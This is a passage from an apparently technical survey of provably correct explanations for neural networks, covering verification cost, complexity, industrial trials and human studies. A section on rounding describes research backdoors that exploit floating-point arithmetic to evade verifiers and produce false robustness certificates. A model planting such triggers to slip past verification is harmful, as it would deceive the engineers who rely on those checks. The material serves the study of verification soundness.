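| Minimal | copies of the network | 304 | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal | each step separately (not guaranteed minimal) | 1 | 34 | 99.9% |
| Minimal | steps in order, with transition rules | 1 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Minimum | copies of the network | 405 | 14 | 29.8% |
| Minimum | each step separately (not guaranteed minimum) | 4 | 35 | 98.3% |
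| Minimum | steps in order, with transition rules | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% |
| Minimum | backwards from contrastive explanations | 39 | 7 | 99.7% |

Using the transition rules roughly halved the average size of the explanations without taking noticeably longer. For TurtleBot, going through the steps in order had a much smaller speed advantage, averaging 764 seconds compared with 1,084 for copies of the network. Explaining each step separately took only 1 second on average but produced explanations averaging 24 features instead of 6.

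In one GridWorld run of eight steps, five of the 64 input values were enough to guarantee the whole path: location readings from the first step and a single reading from the sixth. Bassan and colleagues present this as a meaningful insight, but it should also alarm an engineer. At most one of the five values is among the run's 32 obstacle readings. The robot would therefore have taken the same path whatever the other obstacle readings were, within the limits of the transition rules, and apparently even if some had reported an obstacle directly ahead. Training rewarded the robot only for reaching its target, so it may have learned a route without learning to avoid obstacles. An engineer could check this by placing an obstacle on the path.

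The guarantee depends on the transition rules being accurate. TurtleBot's rules assume that the robot turns by exactly 30° and that nothing around it moves, so the proof would not cover a run in which a person walked past. To keep the rules simple, Bassan and colleagues also chose runs in which every action except perhaps the last was a turn, so these experiments provide little evidence about a robot driving across a room.

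They also tested whether LIME and SHAP could find correct explanations using only as many features as the minimum explanation contained. For single decisions, LIME succeeded in 15% of cases on GridWorld and 20% on TurtleBot, and SHAP in 2% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, the top-ranked features from either method were a correct explanation no more than 2.1% of the time. The test was strict, because a larger selection of features might have been sufficient.

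### Evidence of industrial use

All of these are research networks with small inputs. The GridWorld networks have two layers of eight neurons, and the TurtleBot networks have two layers of 32. TaxiNet's images contain 1,458 grey pixels. By contrast, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial partner's taxiing network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 values. It has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

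As of December 2026, there appears to be no published example of a certified or deployed product whose developers used formally correct explanations. Companies may use them without saying so, but the public evidence consists of research and trials.

The closest case, from Airbus, is a "fatigue digital twin", a network that predicts stresses in an aircraft from 216 load values and is meant to help plan maintenance. *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for this network. Calling a complete verifier once for each input took 18 minutes and 48 seconds per explanation. Adding faster checks and freeing inputs in batches cut the time to 2.14 seconds, because a single bound freed 176 inputs on average. The average explanation also shrank from 107 inputs to 36. On handwritten digits, the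 same changes made the method only about eight times faster, so the much larger gain on the industrial network may not carry over to images.

A maintenance engineer could conclude from such an explanation that the predicted stresses stay within a set tolerance as long as 36 of the loads keep their values and the others stay within their permitted ranges. This could help the engineer decide which loads to measure most accurately.

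Airbus has continued this work. Tutorial slides from ANITI (2026), an AI research institute in Toulouse, list the company's explanation tool, XAIrobas, among verification software. For the published tests of its later FAME method, described in the previous section, Airbus returned to standard research datasets.

Other industrial projects have verified networks without explaining their decisions. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) examines a network that sorts objects on the runway into aircraft, vehicles, people and none of these. Its 224-by-224-pixel images come from Airbus's project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing, which recorded video on 400 flights. Airbus was testing several such classifiers at the time, and the study assessed their robustness. Urban's talk at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates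 for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, likewise concentrated on proving safety properties and treated explanations as a further use of the same techniques.

*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report by the aviation regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods, which underlie these explanations, can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for key objectives in EASA's guidance. But the report does not recommend any particular method or tool, so a manufacturer that submitted a formal explanation as evidence would still have to persuade EASA that it was relevant.

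## What the proofs cost and how large a network they can reach

Computing an explanation can take seconds or hours, depending on the network, the verifier and the conditions the explanation must meet. Better software keeps reducing this time, but some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Finding a minimal explanation takes more work than checking a proposed one, and finding a minimum explanation is far harder.

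### How hard each task is

To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a verifier searches for a counterexample. Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that this kind of search is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Problems in NP have solutions that are quick to check, in this case by running the network on the proposed counterexample. Finding a counterexample can be slow, since every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Confirming that a set is sufficient is harder in one respect, because nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that no counterexample exists.

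The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation with one such query per feature, so the number of queries grows only linearly.

A minimum explanation requires a different kind of search. To find out whether 20 pixels could be enough, one has to ask whether

there is a set S of at most 20 features such that, for every permitted change to the other features, the decision stays the same.

Finding a minimum explanation resembles a game with two moves. One player fixes 20 pixels, then an opponent changes the rest to try to alter the decision. The question is whether the first player can choose 20 pixels that always win. An image of 784 pixels has about 10³⁹ sets of 20, and someone who guesses the right set still needs a verification query to confirm it. Computer scientists call the class of such two-step questions Σ₂ᵖ. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher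 and colleagues, 2026), Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a minimum explanation for a neural network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that class. Unless widely held beliefs about these classes are wrong, no algorithm can always find a minimum explanation with a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

### Whether the worst case matters in practice

One reply is that engineers don't train worst-case networks. SAT, which asks whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, is the standard NP-complete problem, yet chip designers routinely use SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables.

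Verifiers now handle single queries fairly well. The best evidence is an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with time limits that typically ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. The problems include 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex paper. Some of these originally took days and others never finished, but the contest now allows only 116 seconds for each. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and settled 3,108 problems.

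The 94% is somewhat inflated because nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and added constants), but the people who proposed some of the image problems had removed the easy cases. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once.

For minimum explanations, the reply fails even on small tables of data. Refaeli and colleagues tested two exact methods, apparently with a limit of about an hour per decision. The first, which tries every set of features in order of size, found minimum explanations for all 154 decisions on diabetes data with eight features, but for only 14 of 61 on heart-disease data with 13 features and none of 200 on credit data with 20. The second, which uses the hitting sets described in an earlier section, found them for 72 of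 the diabetes decisions, 8 of the heart-disease decisions and 23 of the credit decisions.

Both methods solved all 4,128 decisions on housing data with eight features, but their explanations averaged 1.26 and 1.17 features. Two methods that always find the smallest explanation would have the same average, so at least one of them sometimes failed to find it. Better engineering would probably improve these results. Still, the share of decisions solved fell from 100% to zero as the number of features rose from 8 to 20, as one would expect if the computation required grows exponentially.

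Minimal explanations fall in between. The number of queries is manageable, but on a large network many of the queries never finish.

### When the verifier runs out of time

FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, speeds up the queries and changes what happens when one times out. Consecutive queries usually differ by a single free feature, so much of the work is the same. FaVeX saves the case splits from one query and starts the next from them. It also stores the input that came closest to changing the decision and searches from there for a counterexample, varying only the newly freed feature. It tests features in groups, as VeriX+ does, but switches to one at a time as soon as a single feature fails.

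On a road-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, binary search alone took an average of 477 seconds per image. Reusing the splits cut this to 275 seconds, the faster search for counterexamples cut it to 55, and the switch to single features cut it to 30.

The other change is to the definition of an explanation. When the query for a feature times out, FaVeX can label the feature "unknown" and let it vary in all later queries, instead of keeping it fixed. This sorts the features into three groups: those the verifier proved it could free, those it could not decide, and those for which it found a counterexample, which we might call decisive. The unknown and decisive features together form a sufficient explanation.

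Suppose the algorithm tests the braking network at (1, 1, 1) in the order lidar, camera, radar, and the verifier times out on the camera. The lidar is already free, and the algorithm marks the camera as unknown. When the algorithm tests the radar, all three sensors can vary, and the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0, 0). The radar is therefore decisive. This result is more informative than the standard one, {radar, camera}, because it identifies the sensor that is sufficient by itself.

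A timeout can make the new definition produce a larger explanation than the standard method does. If the verifier times out on the radar first, the radar can vary in the later queries, so the camera and the lidar both turn out to be decisive and the explanation contains all three sensors. The camera and the lidar are decisive here but not indispensable, because the standard method would have kept the radar fixed, freed the other two, and returned {radar}.

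The paper's example, a breast-cancer classifier with nine features, has the same problem. The standard method proves that it can free the eighth feature, but under the new definition that feature counts as decisive. The example appears to violate the formal definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to free any one of the remaining features.

The largest network tested had seven layers, 230,000 activations and 17 million parameters. The table gives averages over just three images per dataset. Each pixel could change by up to 25% for digits, and each colour value by up to 16/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

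| | Digits: standard | Digits: with unknowns | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: with unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the explanation | 452 of 784 | 457 | 731 of 1,024 | 733 |
| Pixels with a counterexample | 0 | 207 | 0 | 467 |
| Undecided pixels | 452 | 249 | 731 | 266 |
| Hours per image | 4.0 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 1.8 |

Under the standard definition, the verifier found no counterexamples in seven hours of computing per photograph. Under the new definition, it found hundreds in about a quarter of the time. This is because counterexamples are easier to find when the unknown pixels can vary too, and a query ends as soon as the verifier finds one.

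FaVeX computed all four columns, so these gains come from the new definition, not the faster algorithm. The faster algorithm saved little time on the photographs. With the new definition, testing the pixels one by one took 6,869 seconds and FaVeX took 6,533. Reusing earlier splits did not help on the large networks, probably because they have so many ReLUs that a split chosen for one query is rarely useful for the next.

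An explanation that keeps 733 of 1,024 pixels is correct but of little use to a person. Even the 467 decisive pixels cover almost half the photograph. These sets are large partly because the range of permitted changes is wide, while the network was trained for changes of only 2/255.

### Networks designed for explanation

Engineers can also lower the cost by choosing a different kind of network. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

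y = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Changing one feature then never alters the effect of another, which makes minimum explanations much easier to find. For example, the additive model

y = 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5

makes the same decisions as the braking network whenever every sensor reads 0 or 1. At (1, 1, 1) the score is 2.5. Freeing the radar can lower it by 2, and freeing the camera or the lidar can lower it by 1. To find a minimum explanation, one frees the features with the smallest effects first. The camera and the lidar together use up 2 of the 2.5, and the radar would bring the total to 4, so the minimum explanation is {radar}. Choosing features with larger effects could never free more of them.

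In a real additive model, nobody knows in advance how far each small network can lower the score. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes how a verifier can bound these effects and narrow the bounds until the order of the features is clear. Each verifier query for these bounds involves a small network with a single input, and many can run in parallel. A binary search of the sorted features then finds the explanation, and the number of further queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Even if some effects are almost equal, the total number of queries is at most linear in the size of the model's description.

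On breast-cancer data, this method took 36 seconds per decision and its explanations averaged 4.0 features. The deletion algorithm, which tested the least sensitive features first, took 637 seconds and averaged 16.3 features. On data about credit applicants (HELOC), this method was slower than the deletion algorithm, at 318 seconds compared with 250, but its explanations were smaller, at 5.6 features compared with 9.5.

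Replacing each query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time on two credit datasets to between 5 and 7 seconds. But a verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on one dataset and 25% on the other, so sampling is a poor substitute for a proof even when each component has a single input.

Additive models cannot represent some rules, such as braking exactly when the camera and the lidar disagree. With the radar reading fixed, the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the two sensors disagree, have the same sum as the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where they agree. If the first two scores are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, so the model also brakes in a case where the sensors agree. Replacing a network with an additive model can also change its decisions. The additive braking model gives the accident's input, (0.3, 1, 0), a score of 0.1,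 so with it the car would have braked.

Refaeli and colleagues study a compromise in which small groups of features can share a component. The braking network has this form, because the radar has its own neuron while the camera and the lidar share one. They prove that finding a minimum explanation becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if no group can exceed some fixed size. The proof turns a logical formula such as "radar, or (camera and lidar)" into a model with one component for each alternative. Each component outputs 1 if its alternative is true, and the model subtracts 1/2 from the total, so the score is positive when at least one alternative is true. Earlier work showed that finding the shortest set of facts that guarantees such a formula is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The theorem does not give the group size at which the hardness begins, so it leaves open whether pairs are enough.

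A linear number of rounds of queries is enough in two exceptional cases. One is a model whose features fall into small, separate clusters, such as {radar} and {camera, lidar}. At (1, 1, 1), the braking network's score is 1.5, and freeing the radar can lower it by 1. Freeing the camera, the lidar or both can also lower it by 1, because the second neuron never outputs less than 0. Once a verifier has bounded these effects, an optimisation program can use the bounds to determine that freeing the camera and the lidar together lowers the score no more than freeing one of them, and it returns {radar}.

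The other exception allows groups to overlap but makes the test for sufficiency stricter. If two components share a free feature, the verifier may give that feature a different value in each, which no real input could do. An explanation that passes this test is sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. For one heart patient, this method returned five features and the deletion algorithm returned eight. The five-feature result proves that no explanation with four or fewer features passes the stricter test, but a smaller one could still be sufficient in the ordinary sense. Refaeli and colleagues incorrectly write that the result proves no smaller explanation exists.

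With separate clusters, the new method found smaller explanations on average than the deletion algorithm on all nine datasets and was faster on seven. On the credit data with 20 features, its explanations contained 31% of the features and took 3.6 minutes, compared with 55% and 27 minutes for the deletion algorithm with its better ordering. Running time rose quickly with group size. On bicycle-rental data, the average was 4 minutes with groups of up to two features and 15 minutes with groups of up to three. With groups of up to four, only 32% of decisions had a usable explanation within an hour.

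Limiting interactions between features seems to reduce accuracy only modestly on such data. On the housing data, a purely additive model was right 86.2% of the time, a model with pairs in separate clusters 87.8%, and a model with every possible pair 88.9%. Refaeli and colleagues also trained unrestricted networks, detected the strongest interactions in them, and built models with only those interactions. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on the diabetes data and from 86.9% to 83.6% on the heart-disease data. Because the test sets were small, these drops amount to four patients and two patients, respectively.

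These results are unlikely to apply to camera images. A pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, and separate clusters of a few pixels each cannot represent the shape of a pedestrian.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

For images, engineers can keep a more general design and use certified training, which adjusts the weights so that a verifier's bounds stay tight. Like ordinary training, it penalises wrong answers on the training examples, but it also penalises cases where the computed bounds fail to rule out a wrong answer on slightly altered examples. The largest network in the FaVeX tests came from research on certified training, and an ordinary network of the same size would probably have been harder to explain.

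The loss of accuracy is much larger here. Ladner and colleagues report that one such CIFAR-10 network, trained for changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and that α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% were both correctly classified and robust. For another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same photographs correctly. If certified training reduced a road-sign network's accuracy by anything like as much, the car would be less safe with the verifiable network than with the ordinary one.

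Some robustness queries remain hard to decide even after certified training. Across six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Widening one of the networks raised its share of undecided queries from 6.6% to 14.3%.

### Transformers, language models and deployed systems

The networks in the explanation experiments above use ReLUs, each of which a verifier can split into two linear cases. Language models are transformers, which are built around attention layers that compute how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. Attention multiplies together numbers that all depend on the input and passes some of them through curved functions, so splitting ReLUs no longer reduces the problem to linear cases.

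VNN-COMP includes two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, kept them small enough to verify, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The two models classify only about 60% and 62% of images correctly, and the verification queries cover changes of up to 1/255 per colour value.

The contest also has a language benchmark. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons classifies the sentence from those numbers, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only this small network, not the language model, over a region that contains the numbers for various rewordings of a sentence. If the language model places another rewording outside that region, the proof does not apply to it.

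Researchers have also begun to prove statements about a network's internals. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses verifiers to find circuits, which are parts of a network that provably reproduce its behaviour over a whole range of inputs. A circuit identifies the components that produced a decision, so it could complement an explanation based on input features. The published tests use image networks, such as the one for taxiing, that are far smaller than language models.

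*ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, works towards verifying large GPT models. However, no one appears to have published a formally correct explanation for a full-sized language model. Such an explanation would probably cover only one word or word fragment of an answer, because the model produces these one at a time, each as a separate decision.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the largest network in the FaVeX tests and two million times as many as the transformers in VNN-COMP. The contest also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the questions about that classifier let only one pixel vary, and an image generator with up to 68 million parameters has just five inputs. To explain a decision about a photograph, a verifier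 usually has to let hundreds of pixels vary at once.

The industrial taxiing network from the previous section has fewer parameters than the largest FaVeX network, but far more inputs. Testing its 216,000 inputs one at a time would take two and a half days per image, even if each query took one second. Testing them in groups would require fewer queries, but *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* still reports times of around an hour per image, for much smaller images and networks trained to be verifiable.

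Collision-avoidance networks like those in the Reluplex paper are much easier to explain. They have only five inputs, so a minimal explanation takes five queries. If a verifier can answer each query within the 116 seconds that VNN-COMP allows for these networks, the explanation takes less than ten minutes.

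## What a correct explanation does not establish

A proof that an explanation is correct establishes only a fact about a mathematical function, even when the proof takes little compute, as it can for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs. An engineer also needs to know whether the program in the aircraft behaves like that function, whether the explanation gives a good reason for the decision, and what a person can do with the explanation.

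### Rounding and the order of operations

Verifiers usually treat a network as if it computed with real numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds almost every result. In the common 32-bit format, for example, the next number that can be represented after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again.

Suppose someone alters the braking network so that its first neuron adds 2²⁴ to the radar reading and the last layer subtracts it again:

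y = ReLU(x1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 0.5

In exact arithmetic nothing has changed, so a verifier that uses it will still prove that {radar} is a sufficient explanation for braking at (1, 1, 1). In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding removes the radar reading. The car still brakes at (1, 1, 1), where the score is 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but at (1, 0, 0) the score is −0.5 and the car drives on, so the explanation is false. If the program adds the two neurons' outputs before it subtracts 2²⁴, rounding also removes the second neuron's signal, and the car fails to brake even at (1, 1, 1). With 64-bit numbers, the car brakes in all these cases.

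In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can defeat real verifiers. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used the gap to build a backdoor. They took a classifier that recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits and added a few neurons that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. When these neurons detect their trigger, the network's accuracy falls to 0.11%. One version, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, failed when it received one image at a time but worked when it received ten.

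Szász and colleagues then tried eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected the easiest backdoor, but none detected the one that responds to the number of digits or the hardest of those that respond to the order of operations. The latter adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. Working from left to right gives 512, but if the program starts with the huge number, the ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight environments they tested used such an order, so this backdoor was never triggered, but a verifier that is sound for every order should have accounted for it.

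These networks were sabotaged, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also examined ordinary ones. Murray tested a certifier that bounds how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes, and certifies an image if the bound shows that the lead can't disappear within the chosen radius. The certifier's developers had formally verified its code, and it computes in exact arithmetic. Murray still found false certificates for three normally trained image networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. Murray also searched the test images at the radii researchers normally use and found no false certificates.

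Murray then added one million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the running network classified differently. A similar change to a network for CIFAR-10 photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

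Rounding therefore looks like a small problem for an honestly trained network, but it could be a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. Explanations may be more vulnerable to rounding than robustness proofs are. Most test images pass a robustness check with enough margin to absorb the rounding. The deletion algorithm uses up that margin, because it keeps freeing features as long as the decision holds, even if only barely. None of these experiments computed explanations, so it is unclear how often this matters.

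One safeguard is to require the winning class to stay ahead by more than the largest possible rounding error. Murray's certifier does this by bounding the rounding error over all permitted inputs. For 32-bit networks, the table shows how much accounting for rounding reduces the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool proved robust. GPUPoly is an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, and Murray counted its rounding error leniently. The two tools used different measures of distance, so only the change within each tool is meaningful.

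| Images | Murray's certifier: exact arithmetic | Murray's certifier: with rounding | GPUPoly: exact arithmetic | GPUPoly: with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

Neither tool lost anything with 64-bit numbers. Murray's certifier lets every feature vary at once, so someone would have to adapt it to check explanations. It also assumes standard rounding and does not cover the special operations of some accelerator chips.

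Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier can be sound for a deployed network only if it makes strong assumptions about the computer. If the order of operations never changes, the verifier can follow that order and its rounding exactly. This approach suits a flight computer with fixed hardware and software better than a data centre. One could also verify the program code itself, including its rounding, but general-purpose tools are not ready for this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a test of several such tools on 912 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The best tool solved 371 correctly, most verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong.

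Contrastive explanations largely avoid the problem because each is based on a concrete altered input, which engineers can run on the actual device to see whether the decision changes.

### Errors in verifiers and proofs that a small program can check

A verifier is a large program, and its mistakes are hard to notice. If it reports that no counterexample exists and nobody else finds one, it may be right, or everyone may have missed one. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2024) therefore trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which lie close to the point where the decision changes and are hard for the usual searches to find. Any verifier that reports no counterexample where one was planted must contain an error.

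One setting of α,β-CROWN certified 10 of the 206 false properties, and the 2023 version of Marabou certified 29. The α,β-CROWN error came from a shared library's code for layers that average the values in a small window. The code was written as if the window always moves by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, although the 2024 version made none on the networks it supported.

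Most of the networks exposed no errors, so these tools are usually right. But the annual verification contest has since adopted the test, and Ladner and colleagues report that one tool still incurred penalties on at least three of the test's problems in the 2026 results. A false "UNSAT" is especially harmful to an explanation because the deletion algorithm would free a feature that the decision depends on and leave it free in every later query.

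Proving a whole verifier correct is close to infeasible, according to Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. It is easier to make the verifier write down its proof and have a much simpler program check it. For the original braking network, suppose the verifier claims that the car always brakes when the radar reads 1. Let f be the output of the second neuron. The certificate tells the checker to combine

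y = x1 + f − 0.5, x1 = 1 and f ≥ 0.

Together these give y ≥ 0.5, which contradicts y ≤ 0, the condition for not braking. The checker only has to add up the constraints, regardless of how the verifier found them. In a larger network, the certificate is a tree that records each split of a ReLU into two cases, with a sum like this one at the end of every branch. Farkas' lemma guarantees that a suitable sum exists whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory.

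In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), producing the certificates added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time. The certificates are often very large because the verifier records many intermediate results that the proof does not use. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove these results as the verifier runs. Their best method cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but made verification 7% to 20% slower.

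The checker must also be trustworthy. Marabou's original checker rounds its numbers and has not been proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement that computes exactly and proved the core of its reasoning correct, though not yet the whole program. On 90 queries about a navigation network for the TurtleBot robot, the replacement took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original.

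An explanation needs only one certificate to establish that it is sufficient, so certification can be practical even though it makes verification two thousand times slower. When the deletion algorithm frees its last feature, the verifier proves that the decision holds with all the freed features varying together, which makes the earlier proofs unnecessary. The counterexamples that show why the other features must stay need no certificate, because anyone can run them through the network. For a network like TurtleBot's, a certified check would therefore take about two minutes, which is fast enough for an accident investigation.

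Proofs are harder to produce for larger networks. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that producing proofs takes a lot of memory and forces the verifier to switch off some of its optimisations. They propose certificates for methods that replace a network with a smaller one, as Bassan and colleagues do for explanations, but had not yet implemented or tested the proposal. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a more general arrangement, in which a small checker written in the proof language Lean examines results from outside verifiers without assuming that any of those verifiers are correct.

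A checked certificate removes the risk of a faulty verifier but not the risk from rounding. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier with formally verified code.

### True reasons that are bad reasons

Marques-Silva describes formal explanations as "model-precise", meaning that they describe the model exactly, but they are no more accurate about the road than the model is. An explanation can be correct even when a car brakes for a false radar detection, or when a network reaches the right answer by relying on something irrelevant.

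Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the inventors of LIME, created an example of the second kind by deliberately training a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The classifier learned to distinguish them by the snow. A sufficient explanation of the answer "wolf" would have to fix enough of the snow pixels to guarantee that answer, and the proof would be equally valid whether the animal was a wolf or a husky. To see the fault, a person would have to recognise the pixels as snow and know that snow does not determine whether an animal is a wolf.

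That person could also be misled, because explanations sometimes include background pixels for a good reason, like the empty tarmac in the taxiing explanations. Testing a suspicion directly is often better. An engineer can fix every pixel of the animal, let the background vary, and use the verifier to check whether the network's answer can change. If it can, the verifier returns an altered background to inspect. Otherwise, the animal alone determines the answer for the permitted changes.

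How useful the proof is again depends on which changes are permitted. Changing each pixel by 5% does not turn snow into grass, and allowing unlimited changes would include backgrounds that no camera will ever record. An engineer could more usefully let the background vary only between snow and grass, for instance by blending one into the other, and accept a proof that covers only those backgrounds.

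Bensalem and colleagues treat explanation as one way to find faults. Their development process includes one search for wrong decisions and another for decisions whose reasons conflict with human perception. Engineers use the failures to improve the network, and formal verification begins only when neither search finds any more. This order makes sense because there is little point in spending hours on a proof about a network with known faults.

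### Whether many explanations add up

A few explanations can completely describe a small system. If each sensor in the original braking network reads 0 or 1, the explanations "the radar reads 1" and "the camera and the lidar read 1" cover all five inputs on which the car brakes. "The radar and the camera read 0" and "the radar and the lidar read 0" cover the other three. A certifier with these four explanations knows the network's decision on every input.

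A correct explanation of a decision about a photograph applies only to photographs that match hundreds of fixed pixels. The next photograph will almost never match them, so even a million such proofs would leave nearly every future input uncovered.

Explanations of individual decisions can still serve as a sample of the network's reasons. Suppose engineers explain 300 randomly chosen decisions, and reviewers find every explanation acceptable. The engineers can then be 95% confident that reviewers would reject the reasons for at most 1% of decisions made under the same conditions. This follows from the formula n ≥ 3/p, where n is the number of explanations and p is the highest rejection rate the engineers will accept. To lower that rate to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to find all of 300,000 explanations acceptable. At the 251 seconds that VeriX+ needed for a road sign on the convolutional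 network, producing them would take 2.4 years of computing, which could be split across many machines. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 5,000 hours.

Reviewing a network's reasons takes far more work than checking 300,000 answers, and it too can miss faults that appear in heavy snow if the sample leaves out those conditions. But it can catch faults that have not yet caused an error. Suppose a network correctly identifies a wolf because of the snow around it. A review of its reasons would expose this and warn engineers that the network may fail on wolves on grass, even if the sample contains none. Measuring accuracy on the same photographs would not reveal the fault, because the answer is right.

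Bensalem and colleagues leave open how guarantees about single inputs might combine into guarantees about a network, and then about a vehicle. They also point out that developers keep improving learned systems after the first version. Every retraining changes the weights, so the old explanations are no longer guaranteed to be correct. Engineers can still reuse them as tests, since one query per explanation shows whether the same features guarantee the same decision in the new network. They should investigate any explanation that fails this test.

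The network is also only one part of the car, so a proof that it commands braking does not show that the brakes work or that no other component overrides the command. Some hazards arise without any malfunction, for instance when a sensor's range is too short in fog. ISO 21448, a standard that Bensalem and colleagues cite, covers such hazards, and engineers have to look for them in the whole vehicle.

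### What people can do with a list of pixels

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* shows an explanation for a handwritten digit and calls it too large to be meaningful. Far fewer pixels are decisive, meaning that they have a counterexample, and these appear to trace how the digit could turn into another. This is the researchers' own interpretation of one image. Their experiments measured computing time and the number of pixels, not whether other people could use the result.

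Someone who receives only one of several minimal explanations, such as {radar}, could also conclude that the other sensors were useless.

Experiments with other kinds of explanation give mixed results. Ribeiro and colleagues showed the wolf classifier to 27 students. At first, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is encouraging, but the fault was crude and snow is easy to recognise.

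In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's complete formula, a weighted sum of a few features, so their explanation was exactly correct. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's answers, but no better at following the model's advice when that would have helped. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because the details distracted them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

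None of these three studies tested sufficient explanations with proofs. The apartment study comes closest, and it suggests that correctness alone does not lead to better decisions. A proof might even do harm if an operator thinks "proved correct" refers to the decision rather than the explanation. Anyone who wants to show a formal explanation to pilots or doctors should first test whether it helps them catch errors.

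### Regions, concepts and prototypes

A simple way to make explanations more readable is to free or fix whole regions instead of single pixels. If engineers divide a 28-by-28 image into 49 squares of 16 pixels, the deletion algorithm needs at most 49 queries and returns a list of squares. The guarantee is as strong as before, because a set of squares is also a set of pixels, but one necessary pixel keeps all 16 in the explanation. The regions can also follow objects in the picture, such as the border of a road sign, its symbol and the sky, if someone outlines them.

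Other designs give the network an intermediate layer whose outputs stand for concepts. Suppose a road-sign classifier computes scores between 0 and 1 for the word "STOP", a red border and an eight-sided shape, and answers "Stop" if

2·word + border + shape − 1.5 > 0.

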